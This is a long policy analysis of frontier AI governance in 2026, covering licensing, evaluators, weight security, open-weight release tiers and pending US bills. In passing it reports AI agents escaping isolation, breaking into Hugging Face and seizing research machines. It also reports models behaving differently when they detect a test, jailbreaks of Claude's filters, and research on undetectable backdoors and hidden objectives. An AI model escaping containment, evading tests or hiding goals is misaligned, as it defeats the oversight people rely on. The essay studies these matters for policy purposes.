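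Licensing needs tests that reveal a danger in time and an authority that can enforce a refusal. This has worked in medicine. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety, and the drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

People who test AI are less sure than Kelsey was about what evidence to ask for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depend on methods that do not exist yet. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which argues for licensing private testers, concedes that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. A model may also behave differently when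 it detects a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be being tested.

A rule about releases also misses earlier harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI was still testing. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would therefore have government staff test models before a company uses them internally. In a similar plan of 30 November, Amodei proposes risk assessments before internal use and possibly a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait.

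### Independent evaluators

An independent evaluator needs access, skill and a reason to report bad news. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is meant to provide all three. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in this group. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had found the fault and the company had ignored its advice. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have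 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

The company would still choose its own verifier. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress likewise lets companies pay their evaluators, so long as the payment does not depend on the result. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this condition is too weak. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the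 factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. But an auditor who hopes the company will hire them again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is fixed.

Government testers avoid that problem and bring another. The June order against Fable 5 showed that officials can act on weak evidence too.

An evaluator can also work inside the company. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic had some at work by the end of November, according to InfoCom. Amodei wants them to have "employee-like access", which would be a large improvement on the six days that METR and Redwood's investigators spent at OpenAI in August. An evaluator who is there every day can see a training run go wrong instead of relying mostly on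 the company's records, as an annual auditor does.

Having inspectors on site does not guarantee safety, though. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's lid. The commission's staff had suspected cracks in that area and drafted an order to shut the plant, but let the owner run it for several more weeks. Embedded AI evaluators have less power than those inspectors, because companies admit them voluntarily under the September pledges. ARI (2026), a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, makes this point about voluntary commitments in general and calls for mandatory audits.

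There may also be too few evaluators. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* argues that a shortage of licensed assessors could work like a ban. The July text partly addresses this by starting the largest developers' duty to hire a verifier one year after Commerce first licenses one with capacity for a client. An early shortage would therefore delay the safeguard and leave those developers free to continue their work.

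### Protecting weights and watching users

Every other institutionalist safeguard assumes that the weights stay where they are. A thief who copies them can ignore the rest.

Developers protect weights by encrypting them, limiting who can access them and capping how much data can leave the building. A closed model as large as Meta's Muse Spark Open, at 816 gigabytes, would take under two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A cap of ten megabits per second would stretch that to more than seven days, which gives guards time to notice the theft. Even if a thief compressed the file to a quarter of its size, copying it would take almost two days.

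RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to attack and describes five levels of security. According to the report, the highest level, which should withstand the best efforts of the most capable states, is years away and would need government help. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Amodei cited protecting weights as one reason for delaying the start of Anthropic's next big training run from November to January. The model itself may also be a threat, since OpenAI's agents gained full control of some of the company's research machines in July.

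Security also conflicts with scrutiny. Each outside researcher with access to the weights is another person who might leak them. Kokotajlo's plan for ten thousand researchers with monitored access would be much safer if they worked through a hosted service, but they would learn less.

The developer can monitor such a service. Automatic filters scan requests and answers, block some of them and alert staff, who can close an account. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude that had new filters. Of 339 participants, four passed all eight levels, and one of them found a single trick that worked on every question. Such filters protect well against a casual user but less well against a determined group that shares its tricks. Monitoring also depends on recognising misuse, and the developer's filters often can't tell an attacker from an investigator. Customers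 must also let the company read their work, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines partly to avoid this.

### Do many observers find faults faster?

Supporters of openness rely on anyone who chooses to look for flaws, rather than on an appointed evaluator. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the idea its best-known form in the late 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If each reviewer independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 63 per cent with a hundred reviewers and 95 per cent with three hundred. The unilateralist's curse rests on the same arithmetic, so anyone who uses it to argue against open release should also accept it in favour of open review. The arithmetic assumes that the reviewers actually look, that they look in different ways, and that each has some chance of finding the flaw.

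People often don't check open-source software for flaws. OpenSSL, which much of the internet used for encryption, contained the Heartbleed flaw for about two years before two teams found it independently in 2014. The project had one full-time developer. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimates that flaws in large open-source projects survive for about four years on average, ranging from about two in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to about seven in OpenSSL. Anyone can read the code of both, but Google pays a security team to search Chromium for flaws and rewards outsiders who find them.

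Comparisons with closed software don't clearly favour openness either. In 2011, Guido Schryen compared 17 widely used open and closed programs and found no significant overall difference in how their makers patched flaws. The maker's policy mattered more than whether the program was open. In 2002, Ross Anderson had given a theoretical reason to expect something like this. Openness helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and under idealised assumptions these effects cancel out.

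The best case for letting many people inspect code is the discovery of a backdoor in xz, a small compression tool that many Linux systems include. Somebody calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust and then slipped the backdoor into a release. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that logins took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to the backdoor before most systems had installed the release. Freund had the code and needed no permission to investigate, but the attacker had also used the project's openness by volunteering to work on it.

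Reports from outsiders also take time to review. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a tool for moving data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless AI-generated ones. The record supports the claim that openness lets a competent outsider find a fault that insiders have missed. It doesn't show that openness leads to faster discovery on average, and when discovery is fast, somebody is usually paying for the work.

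Outsiders have more trouble diagnosing faults in model weights than in source code. Freund could trace the half-second delay he noticed to particular instructions, but someone who notices odd behaviour in a model usually can't trace it to anything a person can read. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. In one case the rate rose from 19 to 27 per cent. Other researchers could repeat the test on the same weights, but CrowdStrike could only guess at the cause.

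Some faults may be practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, even reviewers with the weights and training data could not find the backdoor, however many of them looked.

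Deep access does help when concealment is less perfect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. But most open-weight developers don't publish their training data, so the public usually gets less than the successful teams had. An embedded evaluator could get both the weights and the data. The evidence therefore supports giving deep access to a fair number of paid, independent people over giving partial access to everyone, although only public weights ensure that a developer can't end the evaluators' work.

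Outsiders can also do more to find safety flaws in closed models than they do now. In *Emerging Technology*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes rewards for people who report such flaws and legal protection for researchers who test hosted models without the company's approval.

### Competition, help for defenders and freedom from permission

Competition is supposed to discipline a developer because dissatisfied customers leave and rivals advertise its failures. This works only if customers notice a fault and suffer from it themselves. A company that buys cheap programming help loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon, so competition alone gives little protection against the worst dangers.

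Liability could make a developer pay for harm to people who are not its customers. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under Amodei's plan, a company that followed the safety rules could still face an ordinary lawsuit. Either rule would be a greater burden on developers that publish weights if courts held them responsible for copies they can't see.

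An institution can also create competition. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress, and would stop any company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This is a very strict form of licensing, but it partly shares open-weight supporters' aim of increasing competition.

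The case for giving defenders wide access assumes that they will find and fix more flaws than attackers exploit. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for automatic repair tools. Seven teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The results are strong evidence that AI can help the volunteers who maintain shared software, but weak evidence for open weights, because the teams relied largely on hosted closed models and published their tools rather than models. A government could pay for the same help directly. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the wider draft from which FRONTIER came, included support for the maintainers of critical open-source software.

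The freedom to run a model without permission protects users from the developer and the state. Its defenders assume that wrongful refusals and withdrawals do more damage than the misuse that requiring permission would prevent. The 19 days in which Anthropic's customers had no access to Fable are good evidence that the danger is real. But the same freedom also prevents a justified withdrawal from working. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of image links used to train Stable Diffusion. Runway removed version 1.5 of that model from its page the following August, but many people already had copies and could keep sharing them.

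### Plans, incident reports and whistleblowers

Safety plans commit a company to thresholds at which it will take precautions. They help only if somebody checks compliance and the promises are worth keeping. The July text of the FRONTIER bill would require large developers to follow their published plans and hire an auditor every year, and would forbid them to lie in their release reports. A developer could still weaken its plan if it published a justification within 30 days. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for what a plan covers, but Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three in Congress because it sets no binding safety standards. The AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

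Incident reports let other developers and the government learn from a failure, but only if the developer notices it. Under the July text, a developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, including a loss of control, once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and it said so the next day, so it would probably have met that deadline without having to detect the break-in any sooner. Stricter officials might say that the 72 hours should have started in May, when staff first saw agents getting around their isolation.

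The AI Kill Switch Act shows why the details of such rules matter. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The model behind the breach was unreleased and under test, so the bill would not have covered the incident that prompted it.

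Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees brought 17 per cent of the cases to light, auditors 10 per cent and the main financial regulator 7 per cent. This suggests that protecting staff at AI companies may do as much as hiring auditors. The protection has to cover their money as well as their jobs. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported this, OpenAI released former staff from such promises. But whistleblowing works only if enough people know what a project is doing, and Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need fewer and fewer people.

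### The rules in December 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December. The federal government relied on voluntary arrangements, and the binding rules came from the states and the European Union.

| Rule and status | Main demands | School it follows | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June (voluntary) | Submit models for government tests of cyber abilities 30 days before release | Institutionalist, without the power to refuse | Same request; the last check before copies spread |
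| White House accord of 29 September (voluntary) | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Institutionalist, but the companies police themselves | Meta and Nvidia signed; no Chinese developer did |
| California (in force since January 2026) | Safety plans, release reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Shared safeguards | Same duties, but weight security covers only unreleased weights |
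| New York (from January 2027) | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | Shared safeguards | Much as in California |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | Annual independent audit of compliance | Shared safeguards plus an institutionalist check | Auditors can check the developer but not the copies |
| EU AI Act (in force for general-purpose models) | Documentation for all; testing and incident reports for the most capable | Both | Partial exemption, which the most capable models lose |
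| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Plans, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | Shared safeguards plus institutionalist checks | Releasing weights can trigger a new risk report |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government standards, embedded testers, power to block, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Institutionalist | Officials can block a release only before people have copies |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Government approval for each release | Institutionalist | Approval has to come before publication |
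| Anthropic's draft bill (private) | Tests, plans and registered evaluators; a judge can halt a model | Institutionalist, with a court as a check | Same size thresholds as for closed developers |

Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, describe the June order as a request. The order gives officials no new power to block a release. The accord is also unenforceable, though the White House has tried to hurry its signatories. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company that broke its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

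The state laws mostly require disclosure. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that New York's governor wanted to replace the text of the RAISE Act with California's wording. Her version dropped the legislature's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois adds audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers. Supporters of open transparency can accept most of this because none of these laws lets officials decide who may have a model.

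The EU's AI Act relaxes some rules for open models because openness allows scrutiny, but only while the possible harm is limited. A developer that publishes the weights and basic facts about a model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, need not prepare the technical documents that others must have ready for regulators and customers. It must still respect copyright and summarise its training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10^24, would fall below that line on computing alone. The European Commission also denies the exemption to models whose licences restrict who may use them, so Mistral's Medium 3.5, whose licence has a revenue-based exception, would probably not qualify.

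FRONTIER's July text has no such exemption, though its definitions affect open-weight developers. It counts "releasing a model weight" as a possible substantial modification, so a company that already sells a closed model might have to publish a new risk assessment before it releases the weights. The bill also disregards the risk from information that people can already find from a source other than another AI model. A developer therefore could not justify a release by pointing to an equally dangerous open model, which avoids the moving baseline that weakens many judgements of marginal risk. Another clause is less strict because it covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and a lawyer might argue that an existing open model makes the help public.

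The same text may apply to people it was not meant to cover, because it counts the computing used for a model's original training as well as for later fine-tuning. On one reading, a small group that adapts a very large open model would become a frontier developer and have to produce its own transparency reports. It would not have to publish a plan or hire auditors, since those duties depend on revenue and spending.

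Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights in any of the three congressional proposals. They consider SAFE the strongest because it would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, which is several times the few months by which open models now trail closed ones.

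Anthropic's draft would be harder for officials to use. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), its rules would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. The government could halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

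Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. He has a point, because in June the Commerce Department forced Fable offline without asking a judge. Someone who fears arbitrary government would call the judge's role the draft's best feature. With open weights, though, people might download the files before a judge rules.

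The bills also differ on state law. FRONTIER's July version would have overridden the states' frontier rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI had objected to the same provision in the draft it was based on. He called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the provision made it harmful overall. The revised FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR all leave stronger state laws in place, whereas Anthropic's draft would displace some of them. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the states may still move faster than Congress.

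### Safeguards and the premises they need

| Safeguard | Who puts it first | Premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and testing before release | Institutionalists | Tests reveal the danger in time, and no one else releases an equal model |
| Independent and embedded evaluators | Institutionalists | Evaluators have real access, don't depend on the developer's goodwill, and someone acts on what they find |
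| Protection of weights | Institutionalists | Security can withstand insiders, states and the model itself |
| Monitoring of use | Institutionalists | The developer can recognise misuse, and dangerous users have no equal model to switch to |
| Public scrutiny and replication | Open transparency | Enough skilled people look, and the fault is one that they can detect |
| Competition among providers | Open transparency | Customers can see the danger and have a reason to care about it |
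| Wide access for defenders | Open transparency | Defenders gain more than attackers, and soon enough |
| Freedom to run a model without permission | Open transparency | Wrongful refusal does more harm than the misuse it would prevent |
| Published safety plans | Both | The promises are demanding, and somebody can enforce them |
| Incident reports | Both | The developer notices the incident and the rule covers it |
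| Whistleblower protection | Both | Enough insiders know the truth and can afford to tell it |

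## Deciding release by tested danger

Several proposals would decide whether to release each model based on how dangerous it proves in testing, rather than making one general choice between open and closed. They have some appeal in both camps, because most models are harmless enough to publish and hardly anyone wants to publish one that could help start a pandemic. People can still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before it is withheld, and about who should decide.

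### Tiers of release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that a model should be as open as its developer can show to be safe. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They don't number their tiers, but they describe four outcomes:

| What the assessment finds | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| The risk is low, as they expect for most models | Anyone can download the weights |
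| The model passes a danger threshold but has clear scientific value | Approved researchers can download the weights |
| The model has scientific value, but even approved downloads are too risky or too narrow | Researchers can experiment on a protected copy without getting the weights |
| No form of release is safe | Nobody outside the developer |

The evidence would be a safety case, supported by tests against specific threats such as an attack on a power grid. Özcan and colleagues set no scores to separate the tiers and don't ask for different evidence for each tier. Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and from security agencies that hold classified information. Governments would turn these standards into policy. It is less clear whether an institute or the developer would sign off on a particular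 release.

Approved downloads are modeled on medical research, where scientists apply to use sensitive records such as those of the UK Biobank. Approved downloads are probably the weakest tier, because the weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

To accept this scheme, institutionalists must allow the irreversible release of most models based on tests that may be wrong, while open-transparency advocates must accept that some people will need permission and some models will stay closed to everyone. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that as capabilities advance, some models may eventually be too dangerous to release at any tier, leaving most of the world without them. AGI would probably be one of these models, because its skill at hacking and biology would exceed any threshold that a cautious institute set today. The scheme would therefore keep AGI under institutional control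 unless defences improved a great deal first.

### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

OpenAI used a rule of this kind in the summer of 2025. Its safety policy defines a "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. In August it published the weights of the two gpt-oss models after concluding that the larger one, with about 117 billion parameters, was below High.

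The company tested both the model as released and copies that it had deliberately made as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker is a skilled group with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

The strengthened copy scored three percentage points below o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on professional-level hacking puzzles. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Biology was its strongest field. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it did better than four in five experts on multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, but worse than the typical expert at correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI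 had also halved some of the biology material in the training data, with no clear effect on the scores.

The comparison with other open models changed during the work. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI for biological risks, found that the strengthened copy of gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, the strongest open model when SecureBio's testing began. Then Alibaba and Moonshot released new models that OpenAI found about as capable. If OpenAI had decided a few weeks earlier, it would have found it harder to say that gpt-oss did not add to the capabilities anyone could already download. The comparison was conservative, though, because OpenAI did not try to strengthen its rivals' models.

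OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group gave the verdict. SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the tests, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

METR (2025) worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account, though it says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI ruled out suggestions that would take more than 14 working days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. METR judged that OpenAI had met five of its six most urgent requests. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

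Petropoulos and colleagues say that OpenAI made the decision "without external oversight". This is correct in the sense that no outsider could have stopped the release, but outsiders did look. They could judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous, but not whether it had set the right threshold.

### Waiting until defences are ready

A model that is too dangerous to publish in January might be safe to publish in June, if people have fixed the flaws it could exploit. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes this argument on behalf of a company that publishes open-weight models of its own. It proposes widening access in stages:

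- Defenders use the model on the developer's machines to find weaknesses and repair them.
- Vetted defenders adapt it, still on those machines, to build protective tools.
- Vetted safety researchers study its inner workings.
- The public uses it under monitoring, which shows how people try to misuse it.
- The developer publishes the weights, if the evidence from the earlier stages supports doing so.

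The head start can help defenders who are able and willing to use it. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, and Mozilla used it to find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser (Schneier, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, 2026). Mozilla fixed them, so no attacker can use them against an up-to-date copy. But Firefox has a paid security team and updates itself. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* supports giving defenders better access than attackers, though it notes that many defenders, particularly in critical infrastructure, lack the money, expertise or incentive to use AI for defence at all.

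Thinking Machines has not settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or how to measure readiness. Readiness is much harder to measure for an engineered virus than for software, where a regulator could at least count how many machines have installed the fixes. The company also sells hosted fine-tuning, one of the stages it recommends. It concluded that publishing its own Inkling models would add little risk, based on internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a comparison with existing open models. It therefore did not have to carry out the harder part of its plan, which is to hold back a dangerous model until society is ready.

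Delayed release requires institutionalists to treat control as temporary and release the weights when the evidence supports it. Open-transparency advocates have to let a chosen group use the model first and trust that the release date won't keep slipping. That group can be large. According to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026), OpenAI planned in April 2026 to expand its vetted security programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with the highest tiers getting its new GPT-5.4-Cyber. But Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases could strengthen a few companies and agencies while drawing money away from repairing vulnerable systems. If nobody repairs those systems during the delay, it has the drawbacks of secrecy without the benefit.

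### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would put most of the effort into the repairs. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes a programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", where "differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. His examples include air filters, cheap virus detectors, vaccine instructions that any modern medical facility could follow, and software mathematically proved to be free of certain faults. He wants as much of this as possible to be open, partly because people have reason to distrust medical technology they can't inspect.

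Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, because people who are easy to attack face constant danger or submit to whoever offers protection. He treats the offence-defence balance as something people can change. If his programme worked, more models would be safe to release, but it doesn't provide a way to decide whether to release a given model.

The criticism he found most compelling is that there may not be time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody will have rebuilt the world's software and ventilation by then. He offers two stopgaps. One is legal liability for harm, falling first on users and then on companies that control the AI they offer. He even suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would push owners to secure their equipment, but it would also put some of the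 cost on victims like Hugging Face.

The stronger measure is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army's chips. Buterin considers both measures temporary, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

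An open-transparency advocate who agrees with him this far has accepted a global off switch, which any of three institutions could use by refusing to sign. An institutionalist who does so has given up choosing who may have which model and relies on public defences instead. Both also have to find money for work that often makes no profit. An air filter is plainly defensive, but a tool that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so someone would still have to decide who gets it.

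### Objections to testing, and the replies

Testers can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. Wallace and colleagues list ways they may have underestimated gpt-oss, including small sets of training examples and simple tools. Results also depend on the number of attempts. They estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking puzzles if it got 367 tries at each, which a patient attacker might manage when searching published code. The usual response is to test a strengthened version and demand a margin of safety. Closed models need the same tests, but a developer can withdraw a closed model if the tests prove wrong. Open weights can't be recalled, which is a good reason to demand a wider margin for them.

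Testing a strengthened copy also partly answers the objection that people can add dangerous abilities later, but it covers only the attackers and techniques the testers had in mind. METR points out that its review of gpt-oss did not consider a better-funded group, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and published the result. The weights are only one part of the danger. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* also includes the software that lets a model use tools and the computing power to run it, both of which may improve after release. An institute could retest published models every few months and warn defenders about what it found.

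Whoever sets the thresholds gains power over every developer. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that limits on release also affect whether startups and independent researchers can build new defences. One way to limit this power is to set the thresholds before anyone knows which models will exceed them. METR recommends publishing them and not changing them for each release, or at least showing any change to outsiders before the tests. This would have made the Fable order of June 2026 harder to issue. Setting thresholds in advance does not remove the power, since somebody still has to choose them and update them when the tests become obsolete.

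Developers abroad may ignore the thresholds. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable assessments. Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly warns that one company outside the group of early Mythos users could undermine the shared defence by releasing something comparable. A June 2026 Lawfare article goes further and interprets a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive cyber abilities from bad actors.

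That goes too far for the newest abilities, since Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models in government tests that summer. Özcan and colleagues hope that safety institutes in different countries will agree on common tests. Until they do, a national threshold can delay the spread of an ability but not prevent it. A regulator could waive the threshold whenever a comparable foreign model appears, but then the least careful developer would determine what everyone else may release.

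### One decision under two sets of premises

Suppose a developer has a model with serious hacking ability and expects comparable open models in four months. It can publish the weights now, or give vetted defenders access first and publish when those models arrive. After that, the situation is roughly the same either way.

Let ordinary cyberattacks do 100 units of harm a month. Publishing multiplies this by b, which combines the extra attacks and the better defence of the earlier break-even calculation. Restricted access instead cuts the harm by a share v, but has a fixed cost K, which covers useful work that outsiders cannot do and any abuse of the power to choose who gets in. With a lag of L months, the totals are

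publish now: 100 × b × L

wait: 100 × (1 − v) × L + K.

The institutionalist thinks that wide access favours attackers (b = 1.25) and trusts the regulator to choose defenders well (v = 20 per cent, K = 60). The open-transparency advocate thinks that wide access favours defenders (b = 0.85) and expects the regulator to favour large companies (v = 5 per cent, K = 100). These numbers are invented, but they let the reader change one premise at a time.

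| Premises | Harm if published now | Harm if the developer waits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Institutionalist** | 500 | 380 | Wait |
| Lag of one month | 125 | 140 | Publish |
| Access favours defenders | 340 | 380 | Publish |
| Regulator not trusted | 500 | 480 | Wait, narrowly |
| **Open transparency** | 340 | 480 | Publish |
| Lag of one month | 85 | 195 | Publish |
| Lag of twelve months | 1,020 | 1,240 | Publish |
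| Access favours attackers | 500 | 480 | Wait, narrowly |
| Regulator trusted | 340 | 380 | Publish |

The institutionalist conclusion reverses if the lag is shorter than about six weeks, because the restrictions then cause more harm than they prevent. The open-transparency conclusion holds for any lag. If publishing reduces harm every month, a longer wait means more months without that reduction.

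Changing either school's view of the offence-defence balance reverses its verdict. Changing its view of the regulator does not, though the institutionalist's verdict comes close to reversing. An institutionalist who stops trusting the regulator and an open-transparency advocate who starts to fear attackers now hold the same premises, and with these numbers both should wait. If they thought a bad regulator would do more than 120 units of harm instead of 100, both should publish. An open-transparency advocate who comes to trust the regulator should wait only if restricted access would prevent more than 30 per cent of the harm, which would probably require admitting the volunteers and small firms that such programmes tend to miss.

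The calculation leaves out repairs that keep protecting people after the four months, and counting them would favour waiting. It also treats the premises as known. Someone unsure about a close result has a further reason to wait, because a developer can end a delay early but can't undo a release. Advocates of open transparency reply that temporary restrictions tend to become permanent, so the developer should commit to a publication date at the start. It would then have to decide whether to keep that date if the other models were late. On institutionalist premises it should wait longer, since each extra month prevents another 45 units of harm.
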